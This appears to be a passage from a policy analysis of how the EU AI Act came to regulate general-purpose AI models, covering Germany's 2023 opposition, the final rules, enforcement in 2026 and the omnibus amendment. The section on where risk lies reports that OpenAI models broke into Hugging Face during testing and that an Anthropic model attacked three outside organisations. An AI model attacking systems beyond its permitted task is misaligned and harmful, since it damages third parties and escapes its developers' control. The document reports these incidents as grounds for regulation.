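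In response, 33 industry bodies proposed in a joint letter that model developers and their customers share information and agree on who is responsible for what (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023). Such agreements can work between companies of similar size, but a small firm has little power to negotiate with OpenAI or Google. The industry bodies also rejected special rules for "high-impact" models because they considered the category impossible to measure. They warned that bringing a single AI product to market under the AI Act could cost a company with 50 employees well over 300,000 euros. This figure supports the critics as much as the industry, because the non-paper would not have reduced this cost for firms that sell applications.

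Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, on the cost to model developers. A top model cost about 60 million euros to develop, and the duties Parliament proposed would have cost roughly 600,000 euros, or about 1 per cent of that. The share could be much higher for a cheaper model, since some testing and documentation work does not shrink with the budget. The figure is therefore better evidence for strict duties on the largest models than for the same duties on all models.

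Hacker and Bareis also explained the German position differently. Bareis blamed lobbying and cited a report that technology companies spent more than 97 million euros a year on influencing the EU institutions. That report dates from 2021 and covers lobbying in Brussels in general, so it cannot show what influenced the German government in November 2023. Hacker suspected that the governments wanted to protect their own developers and to signal to investors that Europe stood for more than regulation. He approved of that signal. Like Habeck, he feared dependence on American models, and he compared it to Germany's reliance on foreign oil and gas. He proposed a European research institute with a few billion euros in funding, and technical standards that would give legal certainty to companies that followed them.

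### A biased recruitment tool

A hypothetical case shows the practical difference. A firm with 30 employees licenses a large American model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The model has learned from its training data to score applicants with Turkish names lower than others with the same qualifications.

Recruitment was on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the firm would have had to manage risks, test and document its tool, and provide for human oversight under either approach. The developer's duties would have differed:

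| | Non-paper | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Publishes a model card, possibly with bias studies, and follows a code of conduct | Looks for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduces them, and checks its training data for bias |
| What the firm receives | The model card | Detailed documentation and instructions for use |
| Developer, if it neglects these duties | An authority publishes the suspected breach; no fine at first | An authority can impose a fine |

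Under the non-paper, the firm might have found a useful bias study in the model card, or nothing about recruitment. It could have removed names from the applications and compared the scores of similar candidates. But the model might still have inferred an applicant's background from a school or language, and the firm could not have retrained it. If the bias remained, the firm would have had to change models or withdraw its product. The Act would not have required the developer to reduce the bias.

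Parliament's text would have created that duty, but it would not have guaranteed a fair model. A developer could have tested for bias in English and missed the problem with German applications, so the firm would still have had to test its own tool. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* found that the proposed duties lacked detail and would depend heavily on later standards and guidelines.

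Under the tiered approach, only the most powerful models would have faced stricter duties, so the outcome would have depended on the model. Taylor Wessing noted that a provider would have had to specify possible high-risk uses and give the downstream firm the information it needed to comply. A firm that chose a smaller European model might therefore have received useful documents but less assurance that the developer had dealt with the bias. This partly supports the three governments' fear that tiers would make customers trust smaller European providers less.

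## Where the two sides parted, and what has happened since

Late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, the negotiators agreed on binding rules for foundation models, which the final AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. Germany, France and Italy had failed to keep such rules out of the law, but codes of practice became the usual way for developers to comply with them.

### Germany's approval

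In late January 2024, days before the member states' ambassadors were due to vote on the text, the German government had still not said whether it would support it. The German AI Association, or KI Bundesverband (2024), found this surprising. It criticised parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but warned that rejecting the law would be risky. With European elections and a new Commission ahead, rejection could have left companies unsure of the rules for months, and the association asked whether a political signal justified that uncertainty.

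Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had called the German position a naive calculation, was pleased with the deal. In Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), the transcript of a briefing on 25 January, he said the three governments' opposition had very probably failed. He described the rules for models as narrow and relatively proportionate.

Wissing announced on 30 January that Germany would agree, and the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February. Parliament adopted it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. By agreeing, the German government accepted two tiers of duties, which it had rejected in the non-paper, and fines, which it had wanted to postpone.

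### The final rules

The duties apply even to models trained with relatively little computing power. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Providers must document these models for authorities and downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

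The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 slightly above this threshold. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category, for example because of its reach. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

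A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice, and a provider that does not sign must show it in another way. The Commission can also make a code generally valid. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026.

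| Element of the final Act | Whose position it reflects |
|---|---|
| Codes as the usual way to comply | The non-paper, but with enforceable duties behind them |
| Documentation of every model, with an open-source exemption | Both sides: the non-paper had model cards, Parliament wanted fuller documents |
| One year of duties without fines | Close to the non-paper's observation period, but with a fixed end |
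| Stricter duties for the most powerful models | The critics; the non-paper rejected two tiers |
| Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Parliament, which had wanted a similar duty for every model |
| Summary of training content | Parliament |
| Fines, and an AI Office that can test models | The critics |

Parliament's main loss was the requirement that every developer look for and reduce foreseeable risks. It also gave up most of its sustainability rules. Hacker noted that only a duty to report energy use remained, and called this a missed opportunity.

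### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The German government had argued that a model becomes risky only through its application. This was hard to test in 2023, when models could do little serious damage on their own. By 2026 they could do much more. That spring Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it feared that the model could exploit software vulnerabilities. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, writing in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, reported that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure. It was also the first model to complete, without human help, all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. A July 2026 document from the Council of the EU cites the institute's research showing that the length of cybersecurity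 tasks models can complete alone has been doubling over months rather than years.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during testing, before any customer application was involved. An Anthropic model also attacked three outside organisations during tests, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

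The incidents support the critics' demand for duties on developers, whichever side is right about where the risk lies. A defender of the German position could count a test as a use, since the developer chooses the task and the environment. Even then, the developer is the only user, and rules for products on the market would do little to make it contain its own agents.

The final Act may not cover these incidents either, because it exempts research. In October 2026 lawyers doubted that the Act applies to testing before release, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Farrell likewise thought that the Act covered a model's whole life, including its initial training, if the developer planned to offer the model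 in the EU. The Commission has not yet ruled on the question.

The government's argument has held up better for harm that depends on context. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps both attackers and the engineers who repair them. Björn Ommer, an AI researcher at LMU Munich who spoke alongside Hacker in January 2024, called generative AI an enabling technology, one that people develop so they can build other things on it. He welcomed the growing focus on fields of application.

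Yet even rules for applications can depend on what model developers do. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and others that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals of the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) mention safeguards such as cleaning data and training a model to refuse requests. A firm that licenses a finished model can do little about the data it was trained on.

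### Do codes work without sanctions?

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose a systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, accepted only the safety and security chapter.

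Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In 2023 critics had predicted that companies would walk away from codes. But Meta must still meet the Act's duties and risks a fine if it does not, whereas under the non-paper it would have faced no fine at first.

The contents of the code were also disputed. Stieffatre reports in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* that in December 2024 a parliamentary working group co-chaired by Benifei asked for independent experts to assess systemic risks. In March 2025 eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They objected that the latest draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, when in their view the trilogue had made it compulsory for the most powerful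 models. They asked her to reject any code that weakened this requirement.

Benifei, Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and Voss all signed, as did the former MEPs Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov. The other two signatories, Svenja Hahn and Carme Artigas, are more surprising, because Hahn belongs to the FDP, Wissing's party, and Artigas had negotiated for the member states under the Spanish presidency. Tudorache did not sign. The letter had some effect. The final code requires its signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks, but it names only four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

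From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had duties but the Commission could not fine them, which came close to testing the non-paper's observation period. The comparison is imperfect because developers knew when fines would start. Many gave only brief information about their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some may have been within the law, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Constantin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, found them insufficient.

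The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request receives a second one and then risks a fine. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

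The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, including how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. It had not fined either company.

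OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, so signing it did not prevent the incidents. It is unknown whether the threat of fines would have prevented them, because the break-in at Hugging Face came to light in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission's powers have at least allowed it to demand answers the companies had not volunteered.

Checking those answers is harder. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Three civil society groups and their co-signatories wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Critics made much the same complaint about model cards in 2023. In July 2026 the AI Office had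 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

### Would binding rules have crushed European developers?

In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest model developers and turned to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI models. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that September that having a European language model was not enough for a business and did not justify the investment.

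This happened almost a year before the Act's duties for models took effect. Luminous was also far too small for the systemic-risk tier, so the law mainly required Aleph Alpha to write documentation and deal with copyright. Investors may have worried about the rules in advance, so the timing does not rule out an effect of regulation. But the lack of capital is easier to document, since only a small part of the investment Aleph Alpha announced beside Habeck in 2023 was equity.

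Mistral took the opposite course under the same law and was still releasing large models in late 2026. It raised 600 million euros in June 2024, a month after the Act's adoption, and 1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began. The second round, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, valued it at 11.7 billion euros. Outside estimates put Mistral's larger models above the threshold for systemic risk, so it probably faces the stricter duties as well.

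Mistral did regard the law as a burden. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years, though Mistral signed the code of practice soon afterwards. But Mistral also had far less money than its competitors. OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars that spring, about twenty times what Mistral raised in September. The Act also applies to American companies that offer models in the EU (scope provisions in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

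In January 2024, Hacker thought compliance costs would rarely trouble start-ups building top models, but he expected more difficulty for small and medium-sized companies with high-risk applications. Ommer worried that vague rules could protect large companies from competition, because large companies could afford lawyers and smaller ones might find the risk too great.

EU institutions also see a shortage of capital. In a July 2026 press release, the European Commission (2026) called for continued investment in Europe's own advanced AI and for a new equity scheme to attract private money. The Commission proposed the Act, so it has an interest in blaming something else for Europe's weakness, but the funding figures support its view.

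Mistral's growth is evidence only about the law as adopted. Its rules for smaller models are much lighter than those Parliament voted for in June 2023, partly because of pressure from the three governments. No European developer had to comply with Parliament's version, so Habeck's warning about over-regulation has not been tested under the strictest rules proposed at the time.

### The 2026 amendment

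In 2026 another German government sought to loosen the Act, this time for industrial products. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the EU's rules a "corset" for industrial AI. His government and the centre-right group in Parliament, the EPP, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow the safety laws for their own sectors. The centre-left, including Benifei's group, and several member states opposed this. The dispute held up the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that was also meant to delay the rules for high-risk AI. Talks broke down in late April.

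Green negotiators reacted angrily. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), van Sparrentak accused the EPP of risking AI safety for the sake of the technology lobby and "a handful of German companies who are lagging behind". The press release also blamed Merz by name, whereas the Green MEPs had not blamed Habeck by name in their published statements of 2023. Lagodinsky had already objected in December 2025, when the Commission tried to change the Act's scope through its health legislation.

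The Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partner, were less restrained than the Bundestag Greens had been in 2023. The day before the talks, their Bundestag group sent an urgent letter asking the party's MEPs to oppose any weakening of the Act's common rules for all sectors. They warned that the changes would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

Germany's argument in 2026 was about duplicate rules for the same product, and on this point Hacker had some sympathy. In January 2024 he had criticised the Act for fitting badly with existing laws on medical devices, lending and insurance, and said the overlap created needless bureaucracy.

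The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Germany had hoped for more but decided to approve it, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. The Green group in the Bundestag had asked to keep the original timetable. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for certain products where a sector's own law protects people at least as well, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

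The amendment changed little for general-purpose models. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the EU did not roll back anything already in force, including the duties model providers have had since August 2025. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the Commission remains solely responsible for supervising models and gains more responsibility for systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. A new article lets model developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, but does not oblige them to look for it.

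The delay has produced nearly the reverse of what Germany proposed in 2023. The Commission can now fine the developer of a large model for neglecting its duties, but a firm that uses the model to rank job applicants does not have to follow the high-risk rules until December 2027.
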